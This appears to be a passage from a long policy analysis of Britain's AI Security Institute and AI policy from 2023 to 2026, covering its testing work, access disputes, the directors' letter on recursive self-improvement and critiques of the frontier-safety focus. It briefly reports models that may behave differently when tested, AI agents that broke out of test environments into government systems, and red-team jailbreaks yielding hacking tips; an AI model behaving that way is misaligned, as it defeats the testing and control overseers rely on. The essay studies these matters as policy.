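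Hardly any of the 87 countries that endorsed the New Delhi text have a company that builds frontier models. Their governments can do little about how engineers in California test a new system, but they can try to get cheaper computing and better training for their own people, so the texts turned to those subjects as more of them joined. The Seoul statement suggests that such countries were willing to accept frontier risk as a subject when it came with things they wanted. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines all signed it, and it had both a passage about AI systems that copy themselves and a long section on inclusivity. Bletchley could focus narrowly on frontier risk because Britain chose a short guest list and wrote the first draft.

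It is harder to test whether safety advocates had too few contacts outside Britain and America. Most of the organisations that worked on the British policy were based in those two countries. But Bengio is Canadian and had an official role throughout, and ten civil society organisations had seats in the French working group, so safety researchers could, at least formally, put their case to later hosts. In London they also had sympathetic people, such as Clifford and de Zoete, working directly for the prime minister. No one in a comparable position is known to have pressed their case in Paris or New Delhi. If the lack of such insiders explains the shift, the community's success in 2023 depended on a few well-placed people in London, and its reports and papers were not enough to repeat it elsewhere.

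## Has the institute kept its value since 2023?

The later summits turned to other subjects, but the institute that Sunak launched at Bletchley kept working on frontier risk. It has worked under three prime ministers from two parties. Keir Starmer inherited it when Labour won the July 2024 election, and Andy Burnham inherited it when he became prime minister in July 2026. Four months later, Burnham quoted its directors to Parliament as a reason to change Britain's AI policy.

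### A new name under Labour

Labour kept the institute when it could easily have closed it or merged it into something else. The institute was eight months old, no law protected it, and most people associated it with the prime minister who had just lost. Starmer also made Jade Leung his adviser on AI while she was still the institute's chief technology officer, so it had somebody in Downing Street under a government that had played no part in founding it.

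Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the change from "Safety" to "Security" in the institute's name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after Vance's speech in Paris. The institute would concentrate on risks to national security and on crime, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would run a new team on criminal misuse with the Home Office. Its remit no longer covered freedom of speech or bias, including work like its Bletchley demonstration of class bias in a chatbot.

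The institute kept studying loss of control after it was renamed, although its new name suggests a focus on espionage and hacking. In May 2026 some staff were studying whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, The Star reported. The institute also continued its research on how chatbots change people's political opinions, and published a large study of it in the journal Science. People worried about discrimination lost much more from the renaming than people worried about superintelligence did.

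### What the money bought

By May 2026 the institute had about 100 employees, up from just over 30 researchers two years earlier, though the first figure includes staff who are not researchers. The Star put its government backing at £360 million (about $480 million), against about $10 million that year for its American counterpart. The British figure covers several years, but even spread over six years, it would be $80 million a year, eight times the American figure. The top salary below the senior leaders had risen to £145,000.

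Much of the institute's work is attacking models to test their safeguards. The staff who do this, known as the "red team", took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. Staff have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested. Xander Davies, who leads the team, told the New York Times that the companies try to fix what his colleagues find and report back. His account partly answers the MPs who asked in 2024 whether the tests changed anything, though he is describing his own work.

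The institute's best-known result came in April 2026, when it published findings on Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public for fear that it could find and exploit flaws in the world's computer networks. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In other tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network much faster than a skilled human hacker, who would need about 20 hours.

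Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the institute can compare these models with closed ones without asking permission. According to the AI Security Institute, two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a company refused it access, the institute could therefore still learn roughly what that company's models could do half a year earlier. That would help with planning, but it would be too late to warn anyone before a release.

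In the Tech Policy Press article *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call the institute "highly effective". They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, building testing software that other countries' institutes now use, and bringing scarce technical people into government. Their evidence comes from the science department's annual report, the institute's own blog and the Civil Service Commission, all parts of the British state with some stake in the answer. Imitation abroad is better evidence. Australia opened its own AI security centre in 2026, a year after Leung went there to meet government leaders, and by May the Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that somewhat resembled the British approach.

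### A pledge, a departure and a refusal

On the eve of the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026, Burnham told reporters that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a worldwide agreement on AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports his argument that Britain could act as an "honest broker" because of its good relations with the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of bodies such as the institute. Burnham said that warnings from people who knew about AI had made him think again, although he did not want to become a "doom-monger". The next day he met Donald Trump, who had acknowledged some risks from AI but called warnings of an existential threat a hoax.

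On 23 September the government announced that Leung would give up her full-time posts as the prime minister's adviser and the institute's chief technology officer at the end of the month, for personal reasons. She would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the prime minister's AI Taskforce, a new body that reused an earlier one's name. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), credits her with a leading role in setting up the institute and promises a new adviser "in due course". Burnham kept her expertise, but the institute lost the person who had worked full-time both there and for the prime minister.

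The next day Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the institute until American officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies" and said the rule applied to every new frontier model. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model that had made the institute well known in the spring, saying that only certain American organisations could use it.

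In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. The newest models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, came out on 22 September, the day Burnham met Trump. That week, the prime minister was citing the institute's expertise as a reason for Britain to lead, while his closest ally was restricting what the institute could see.

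The US government soon reversed course. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with Britain before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report.

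### October's measures and the missing powers

The government announced a set of security measures on 12 October. Ministers would extend two pilot schemes that had used frontier AI to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government computer systems. They would also consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and prepare for emergencies involving AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says that ministers would look at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill against "AI loss of control risk", and so at whether hospitals and utilities needed legal protection from it. Britain had failed to get the words "loss of control" into the Bletchley Declaration three years earlier.

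The same announcement confirmed that the institute was now testing the latest generation of models. If these were the September releases, the public had by then been using them for almost three weeks.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, compared the institute with the factory inspectorate of 1833 in a speech that day. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, recalls that earlier laws to protect children in mills had achieved little because the state had nobody to enforce them, and that four inspectors were a modest but important start. This is a good argument for the government employing more than a hundred technical experts. But the institute's staff need a company's agreement to test a closed model before its release, whereas the inspectors of 1833 could enter a mill without the owner's consent.

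In a PoliticsHome article on 23 October, *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose and described it as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded in November that it could no longer take privileged access for granted. They suggested that it rely less on testing before release and do more to support British firms that check AI systems and to study neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Ministers would have to widen its remit for some of this. These changes would make the institute less dependent on access given as a favour, but if it mainly helped other testers, it would have less information of its own to give a prime minister.

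A day after their article, MPs recommended legislation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) praises the institute's work as "invaluable" and then lists ten gaps around it. Britain has no legal power to obtain models, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no power to halt a release. Nothing obliges a company to act if the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company does not. (Labour had promised an AI bill before it took office, and it still had not introduced one.)

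A statutory power to demand models would have helped less in September than it might seem, because the companies had been cooperating until the American government stopped them. The committee points out that most of the firms building the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. Parliament could require tests before a model is sold in Britain. A company under orders from Washington not to share its model would then have to disobey one government or delay its British launch. That would give Britain some bargaining power, but it wouldn't guarantee access.

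### The letter of 29 November

In the last week of November a cyberattack forced services offline at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and state pensions. On Saturday 28 November Burnham telephoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind to ask what they were seeing in their own research. The next day he received a four-page letter from the institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). On Monday he quoted it to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and No 10 published it.

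The directors wrote that AI companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it highly uncertain how far this would go, but at the extreme, AI might build more capable AI with no human involvement, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. They believed, again with great uncertainty, that on the current course AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also warned that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), and that no reliable evidence showed these techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems.

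The firmest numbers concerned hacking. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete alone had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, and the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Testers usually measure a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it. A system that could complete a one-hour task would, a year later, complete one of nearly three hours at the older rate, or more than five hours if the doubling time were five months.

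Burnham was less cautious than his advisers. He told the committee that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". A Reuters report in The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter, but the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) shows that they were Burnham's own comment on it. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* on recursive self-improvement, published the same day, said that progress could slow down as well as speed up and that people still set research priorities.

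He then put forward four principles. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the AI companies, should check whether developers are managing the risks. And AI should be a force for good, kept out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on these principles, named after the city region where he was mayor. He also credited Rishi Sunak with founding the institute, which he called a "global asset". A Labour prime minister gains little by praising a Conservative one, so this praise counts for more than what ministers usually say about bodies they set up themselves.

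The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) reports that the Budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review. The statement sets aside no share for the institute, and computer security for every school and council in the country could use up most of the money.

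### Would Burnham have acted anyway?

The letter cannot have produced the policy. It arrived a day before the hearing, which was too late for anyone to devise four principles and a Cabinet committee in response. Burnham had already spoken to two of the company heads by then, and ten weeks earlier he had promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The institute also had an explainer on recursive self-improvement ready to publish that Monday, so officials had evidently planned the day together. The letter put advice he had probably already heard into a form he could read aloud.

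Burnham said his intervention drew on the institute, his conversations with the AI companies, and other leaders. Either of the last two might have been enough to make him act. He told MPs that people in the companies, including Anthropic, were worried that things were speeding up without guardrails and thought governments needed to intervene. In September Amodei had publicly called on governments to "pace the frontier". By the end of that month, several heads of state had also issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, and Brakel (2026) had responded to it for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*. Most countries have nothing like the British institute, yet some of their leaders had reached a similar position.

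Cyberattacks gave the prime minister another reason. The National Cyber Security Centre, a different body, received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Investigators were still examining the attack on the DWP, but the government suspected from its speed that the attackers had used AI. These events explain the promised review of every department's defences and the new money for cybersecurity. They do much less to explain why he talked about machines that build their own successors, since a government that feared only hackers could have limited its response to improving cybersecurity.

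Public opinion was also moving. Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had become a leading issue since July. Narayan said in October that the public had heard "extraordinary predictions" from AI companies and their employees in recent weeks, and was right to expect a response. The Commons committee noted that AI agents had broken out of test environments and got into government systems. The King was also holding meetings about AI.

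None of the four principles was unique to the institute, and Parliament may have supplied some of the content too. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, said that Burnham's principles echoed many in the report his committee had published twelve days before. Byrne has an interest in saying so, but his committee's list does include independent checks and incident reporting. Trump's AI task force had also told developers in October to report security incidents.

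The decision to act seems to have had more causes than it needed. The prime minister was due to take the G20 chair, a government department was under attack, and AI executives were asking for rules. A British prime minister in that position would very probably have made a speech about AI in the autumn of 2026 even if Sunak had never founded an institute.

### What the institute supplied

Without the institute, Burnham's advice that weekend would have come mainly from the company heads he telephoned, a cyber agency with a narrower job, and outside researchers. Sunak was in roughly that position in 2023, so critics could accuse him of letting the industry dictate his position. Burnham could cite civil servants who had tested the models and had no commercial interest in them.

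Some of the test results were the institute's alone. Its cyber figures came from its own measurements on models from several companies, some of which it had examined before their public release. It had much less evidence on recursive self-improvement, the subject that dominated the hearing. In May the companies were not telling its researchers how they trained and built their leading models, which is where the evidence about AI building AI is found. The most direct outside estimate came from METR, the American non-profit, which reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025 and that AI's help with the research probably explained most of the change. Byrne reminded Burnham that Anthropic had blacked out much of the evidence behind such work. The institute's letter gave official weight to the concern about recursive self-improvement, but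 others were at least as well placed to document it.

Its value as a trusted channel is harder to measure and may be greater. The institute works with the security agencies, can brief ministers in secret, and can publish when a minister asks. A charity that wrote the same four pages would have been one voice among many. Burnham would have had to ask somebody in government whether to believe it, and in early 2023 hardly anyone in the science department could have told him.

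Several of the people in that channel had been there from the start. Of the letter's two signatories, Henry de Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser and Nate Burnikell had been the taskforce's head of safety. Hogarth was still chairman in May 2026, and Leung had joined before the Bletchley summit. This continuity was not automatic, because de Zoete left government in 2024 before returning, and an official from GCHQ was running the institute as late as May 2026. Neither signatory began in the safety community, since de Zoete came from Conservative politics and Burnikell from the career civil service. By 2026 both were putting the community's central worry to a Labour prime minister in their own names.

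People who took frontier risk seriously in 2023 founded the institute and hired for it, so it is not surprising that its leaders took the risk seriously in 2026. Their letter is therefore weaker evidence that the danger had grown than a letter from initially sceptical officials would be. This is less of a problem for the cyber measurements, because other testers can repeat them.

### Capacity and promises

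The staff, testing software and working relationships with companies all existed before Burnham took office, and he could use them within weeks. Most of the policies he announced are at an earlier stage.

| Measure | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of AI incidents and near misses | 12 October | Ministers studying how it might work |
| Protection against loss of control in the cyber bill | 12 October | Under consideration, and the bill not yet law |
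| International technical standards | 12 October | Institute to publish details before the G20 meets in Miami |
| AI Cabinet Committee, chaired by Burnham | 30 November | Announced |
| Outside evaluation of frontier models | 30 November | An offer of help from the institute, which companies may decline |
| Manchester Compact | 30 November | Four principles for discussion |

Only the Cabinet committee is entirely within Burnham's control. The compact needs the agreement of governments that signed a declaration in New Delhi that did not contain the word "risk". Britain hopes to conclude it at the leaders' summit in November 2027, but Burnham conceded that the world could not wait that long. He also needs the cooperation of Trump, whose officials showed in September that they could cut off the institute's access to American models by asking two companies.

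## Did the early focus on frontier safety backfire?

Burnham depends on companies that can refuse him partly because Sunak chose voluntary testing over legislation in 2023. Critics blame that choice, and the accompanying focus on frontier risk, for several harms. These claims should be tested in the same way as the supposed benefits, by asking whether Britain would have seen the same results under ministers who had never worried about existential risk.

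### Present harms

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was "a missed opportunity" (Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023)). The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated the letter with two digital rights groups. Signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO. They objected to a "closed door event" that focused on remote risks from systems whose makers wanted to shape the rules. They wrote that millions of people already faced harms such as "being fired from your job by algorithm", unfair profiling for a loan, or discredited predictive policing.

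The simplest version of the argument is that ministers have limited time, so the more they spend on superintelligence, the less they have for tackling discrimination. Müller and Spielkamp add a philosophical version in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. If even a 1 per cent chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people now alive, because of all the future lives at stake, then present harms can never come first. Some longtermists may set priorities this way, but a prime minister with an election to fight is less likely to.

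In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read headlines about existential risk, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophic headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

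Headlines can change what officials work on without reducing the public's worries. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, makes this point about the experiments, which do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Britain has two clear examples of institutional displacement: officials planning the summit left bias to "existing international processes", and ministers removed it from the institute's remit in 2025.

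It is harder to find a protection against present harms that Britain lost because of the early focus on frontier safety. The March 2023 white paper, published before the turn to frontier risk, left discrimination to existing regulators. The government still relied on specialist regulators in November 2026, when it answered the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee had heard about AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, and about systems that flagged workers for discipline without reasonable cause. It found the law "patchy and confused". But it described the government as focused mainly on growth, though also acting on some risks, especially to national security.

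An example from Amnesty International UK supports that diagnosis. A week before Bletchley, Sunak praised AI tools for catching benefit fraudsters, and Amnesty's Damini Satija complained that he had ignored research showing that such systems discriminate. He overlooked a present harm because he liked what the technology could do for the state, and a prime minister with no interest in superintelligence could easily have made the same speech. Records of how many officials worked on discrimination before and after the summer of 2023, and where any of those officials went, would show whether frontier safety took staff from that work or added new ones.

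### The missing AI bill

A voluntary institute can also give ministers an excuse to wait. Sunak announced the institute in the same speech in which he declined to rush to regulate, arguing that understanding the models had to come first. When the King's Speech left out an AI bill less than a fortnight later, an official admitted that the government had no plans for one, according to Research Professional News' *Government official admits there will be no AI bill*.

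By the summer of 2024 both main parties seemed to be moving towards a law. Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech*, a law firm's commentary, mentions persistent rumours that the Conservatives had been working on a bill to make AI companies' promises on safety assessment compulsory. Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies building the most powerful models, according to IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*. In July the new Labour government's first King's Speech said, more vaguely, that ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", according to Bird & Bird's *Labour’s plans for AI regulation in the King’s speech*.

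In November 2024 Peter Kyle said he would legislate within the next year. A central aim was to hold companies to their Bletchley agreement on pre-release testing, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*. The bill stalled after Donald Trump returned to office. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributes repeated delays to fear of a backlash from his administration. One source said officials had prepared a bill before Christmas, but ministers feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. A senior Labour source said there were still "no hard proposals".

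Others also traced the delay to Washington. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons technology committee, warned that ministers might be trying to align themselves with Trump. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* notes that the media presented the change of course as one of several moves to avoid American tariffs. A government spokesperson still promised a public consultation "in due course", according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. About a year later, Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* complained that there had been neither a consultation nor a bill. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026 listed 37 bills, and the closest they came to regulating AI was a plan to let firms test new products under temporarily relaxed rules (Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*).

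Burnham gave AI a higher priority but did not bring a bill forward. In September 2026 the human rights committee called for dedicated legislation and a new regulator. The same week, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, which the government called the wrong approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Britain had also not signed a Finland-led declaration that AI must stay under human control (Wingate, 2026, *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. On 30 November Burnham indicated to MPs that common international principles should come before further national law. Two days later the government still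 had no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

The people who explained the delay after 2024 named American pressure, tariffs and investment as causes, and none named the institute. The proposed law relied on the institute, since a duty to submit models for testing requires a body that can test them. Burnham's announcement is closer to what the critics describe, because he offered companies voluntary help from the institute on the same day he put off a bill.

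Other countries provide a rough check. Switzerland's government decided against a general AI law in February 2025, and New Zealand's chose that year to rely on existing laws, though neither country had a comparable institute. South Korea opened an institute in November 2024, and its parliament passed an AI law the following month. So governments without an institute also avoid legislating, and having one does not stop a government that wants a law. Switzerland and New Zealand are imperfect comparisons because they had hardly any frontier developers to regulate.

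The critics' argument is strongest for Sunak's last year in office, when he might have faced more pressure to legislate if he had no institute to point to. But he had ruled out a new law in March 2023, before the institute existed, so it probably did no more than make an existing preference easier to defend. The advice ministers received in the winter of 2024–25 would be the best evidence on Labour's delay. If officials told them that voluntary tests made the bill less urgent, the institute deserves more of the blame.

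### Ministers' enthusiasm

Warning that AI could end civilisation also implies that it may be the most powerful technology ever built. A minister may remember the claim about its power and forget the warning. Demis Hassabis's two briefings fit this account well. In 2023 he advised Sunak on whether AI posed an existential threat. Dunn reports that in November 2024 the science minister, Patrick Vallance, introduced him to Keir Starmer's cabinet, where he presented AI as a solution to the government's problems. Simon Case, then head of the civil service, remembered "real enthusiasm" among ministers who had just discovered how hard governing was, and said the presentations made them think AI was "the way out of this problem".

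Two months later the government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, based on a review that Starmer had asked Matt Clifford to lead. Shearer and Davies, in *Code Dependency*, list its three aims: to provide computing power, data and skilled people; to spread AI through public services and business; and to support British AI companies. Kyle then described AI as "a £45bn jackpot" for the public sector. The 2025 Spending Review gave £2 billion to AI through the plan while telling departments to make large savings. In March 2026 the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, said Britain should adopt AI faster than any other major economy.

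One of Dunn's interviews suggests that frightening forecasts can encourage this kind of ambition. He asked a senior government adviser on AI what form the coming change would take, and the adviser referred him to the work of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner had predicted that billions of "vastly superhuman" AI agents would remake the economy and world politics by the end of the decade, a forecast that readers can take as a reason either to be cautious or to hurry.

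But Britain was enthusiastic about AI before it turned to frontier risk. Dominic Cummings wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day in Downing Street in 2019, and hoped to use technology to remake the state. The taskforce of April 2023 was mainly a growth programme. The Tony Blair Institute, whose main funder is the foundation of the American technology billionaire Larry Ellison, told ministers in 2024 that AI could save £37 billion a year. On Case's account, the cabinet was attracted by the prospect of easing pressure on the budget, which doesn't depend on believing in superintelligence. France and India also courted AI investment eagerly, though neither had built its policy around catastrophic risk.

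*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, questions the general claim that talk of existential risk creates hype. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and the faster development that followed made more people worry. This explanation also fits the British government, since ChatGPT came before both Sunak's concern about AI risk and Starmer's optimism about AI.

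The events of 2023 probably did help Clifford, one of the enthusiasts. Shearer and Davies saw his selection as a sign of continuity because he had been instrumental in founding the institute, and without that record Starmer might have asked somebody else. Clifford was also more careful than some of the ministers he advised. Months before the cabinet meeting, he had said that government had no convenient "holes" for AI to plug and that real savings would need "hard and painful" rebuilding. Hassabis hardly needed the summit to get a hearing, as he ran Britain's best-known AI company and had just won a Nobel Prize. The cabinet minutes might show whether anybody that day mentioned what Hassabis had told Sunak, but governments normally keep such papers closed for 20 years.

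### The backlash against "doomers"

Safety advocates may also have made enemies who later took power. On this argument, warnings of extinction led to demands for regulation, companies and politicians organised against them, and by 2025 these opponents were rejecting safety work as well as regulation. The AI Now Institute's American example is SB 1047, a Californian bill on the most advanced models. Eight Democratic members of Congress told the state's governor that the bill could harm innovation, and he vetoed it. The institute thinks this fight "opened the floodgates for pitting regulation against innovation". Republicans then targeted groups that wanted similar laws, and in April 2025 Senator Ted Cruz was investigating an AI non-profit.

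This is reasonable evidence of a backlash against safety advocates in America, but Britain had little to do with it. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, but Biden's officials had begun drafting it in the summer before Bletchley. The race with China was already changing American policy under Biden. In October 2024, before the election, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued for investing in AI at full speed to secure the country's position. China was still a reason for resisting rules in September 2026, when Trump told the United Nations that he would oppose attempts to rein in "super intelligence" (Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*). American companies also had money at stake and would have fought costly rules whatever a British prime minister said.

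Europe also had its own reasons to deregulate. The AI Now Institute attributes the EU's drift in that direction to electoral gains by the right, a growing tendency to treat AI as a security matter, and pressure from Trump. President Macron wanted French nuclear power to attract data centres, a policy he summed up in Paris as "plug, baby, plug", and he would have wanted this without Bletchley.

Bletchley gave opponents of the safety agenda something to react against. JD Vance's remark at the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about safety would have made little sense if earlier summits had not focused on it. Yet without Bletchley there might have been no series of summits for France to redirect, so when the series stopped being a forum for safety, it lost a benefit that Britain had created. The British summit did net harm only if it left safety less popular than it would otherwise have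 been. French planning papers that named Bletchley as an example to avoid, or testimony from Vance's staff, would be evidence of that.

### One party, one movement and a few companies

The worry about party politics is the easiest to check. Labour promised to legislate on the same small group of companies, kept the institute, and eventually credited Sunak with creating it. When Burnham presented his principles in November 2026, Byrne, a fellow Labour MP, pressed him on whether the companies would accept them but did not question the subject.

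The association with effective altruism lasted longer. Müller and Spielkamp describe a "general encroachment" of the movement's ideas, staff and money into politics. Their main example is American. A fellowship from Open Philanthropy placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, before Heinrich became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. In Britain, the early taskforce also hired through a small network. This may have lost safety advocates some allies. The TUC's member unions represent 5.5 million workers and would have been useful supporters of a binding law, but its assistant general secretary, Kate Bell, complained about "tech bros and politicians" after the preparations for Bletchley. A wider guest list might have reduced that resentment with few drawbacks, though it would not have removed the disagreement over which risks matter most.

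The ties to companies are the most serious part of this complaint. Shearer and Davies admire the institute, but fear it could give large technology firms "free services (and free PR)", because public money pays for tests of their products. Sunak now advises Microsoft as well as Anthropic. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham planned to call OpenAI after his November calls to Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That would mean he had consulted the same three companies as Sunak did in 2023.

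Much of the government's closeness to AI companies would exist without the early focus on frontier safety. Dunn found more than £476 million in government contracts for AI consultancy, mostly since 2022, and 60 members of the House of Lords with a declarable interest in an AI company. A former head of Amazon UK runs the competition regulator. George Osborne, a former chancellor who had no part in the summit, took a job at OpenAI. A British government interested only in growth would have courted the same firms, with fewer officials able to check the firms' claims.

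The focus on testing frontier models also made the institute dependent on the few companies that make them, because Britain let those companies choose whether to share their models. Any government that wanted to examine the models would have needed the companies' cooperation, but the British government could have asked Parliament for legal powers to require access while enthusiasm was high. The clearest test of the companies' influence over the institute would be whether it published a finding that one of them wanted to suppress. So far the institute has published embarrassing results about Anthropic's safeguards and has kept working with the company.

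### Which claims have the best evidence?

Of the three charges in the complaint about ties, the strongest evidence is for dependence on a few companies. Britain's loss of access in September 2026 showed the risk of relying on a voluntary arrangement. The charge of partisanship is wrong. On effective altruism, the evidence shows more clearly that some groups felt excluded than that policy was damaged.

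The claim that frontier safety displaced attention to present harms has the second-strongest evidence. The narrowing of the summit and of the institute's remit is documented, but ministers had left discrimination to existing regulators before they took up frontier risk. The claim about the AI bill ranks third. The bill was certainly delayed, and Sunak did link the institute with waiting to legislate, but nearly everyone who explained Labour's delay pointed to Washington or to investment. The claim that warnings made ministers keener on AI ranks fourth. The mechanism is plausible and a few episodes suggest it, but ministers had plenty of other reasons for enthusiasm. The evidence that Britain caused the backlash is the weakest, although this is the claim that safety advocates in America have most reason to take seriously.

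## What would the government have done without the safety community?

Whether the focus on frontier risk did good or harm depends on what ministers would have done instead, which depends on which people and groups we assume were absent. Suppose that in January 2023 neither the British safety groups (GovAI, CLTR and CSER) nor the American charities behind the pause letter and the extinction statement existed, and that the safety researchers who later joined the taskforce had chosen other careers. ChatGPT would still be a sensation, Sunak would still be prime minister, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei would still run their companies. The security services would still worry about hackers and biological weapons.

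Clifford and de Zoete would have kept their jobs in this version, because neither was known for worrying about existential risk before 2023. De Zoete could therefore still have arranged the company briefing in May, and it could still have alarmed Sunak. Hogarth's role is less clear, because he would have had no pause letter to sign but might have written his essay anyway. The campaigners at The Citizens complained in *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) that the taskforce contained adherents of effective altruism. Removing only those people would have changed much less, since Ollie Ilott and the security officials on the advisory board would presumably have stayed and hired others.

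The company heads are harder to separate from the community, because some of their warnings came out of it. If nobody had spent the 2010s writing about superintelligence, Sunak's visitors might have talked only about productivity. OpenAI might not have existed, nor might Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI to put more weight on safety. A counterfactual without any of this makes the community's influence look enormous, but it also removes much of the AI industry. The narrower counterfactual is more useful for judging what advisers and charities achieved in 2023.

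### Building British AI

In 2023 the government would most likely have kept to the plans ministers had already announced by April, since neither light regulation nor the £100 million for British models and AI in public services depended on people who feared superintelligence.

The money would probably not have produced a British rival to GPT-4. Any competent chairman would have recognised Hogarth's point about the cost of training, so the money would naturally have gone to computing, smaller models and public-service pilots. The government would still have funded some safety work, because Donelan wanted businesses to trust the technology.

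Japan's government has committed more to such a programme. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening Japan's AI safety institute, reproduces the instructions that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi gave ministers in December 2025. More than 100,000 officials were to have access to a government AI tool from May 2026. Japan was to develop its own general-purpose model for robots, and the state would invest over one trillion yen. Her second instruction, listed before those on the model and the investment, was to strengthen the safety institute.

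A government preoccupied with growth can therefore want a safety institute too. The Japanese officials even proposed that the institute's purpose should be to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. But Takaichi gave her instructions two years after Bletchley and had Britain's institute as an example, whereas Sunak had no such example in April 2023.

### A summit about opportunity

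Without the safety community, Britain would still have wanted an international role, and it would still have had the House of Lords committee's old proposal for an AI summit in London. Later summits have shown that leaders will travel to discuss other aspects of AI. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the American think tank CSIS, noted before the Paris summit that safety would be only one of the summit's five topics.

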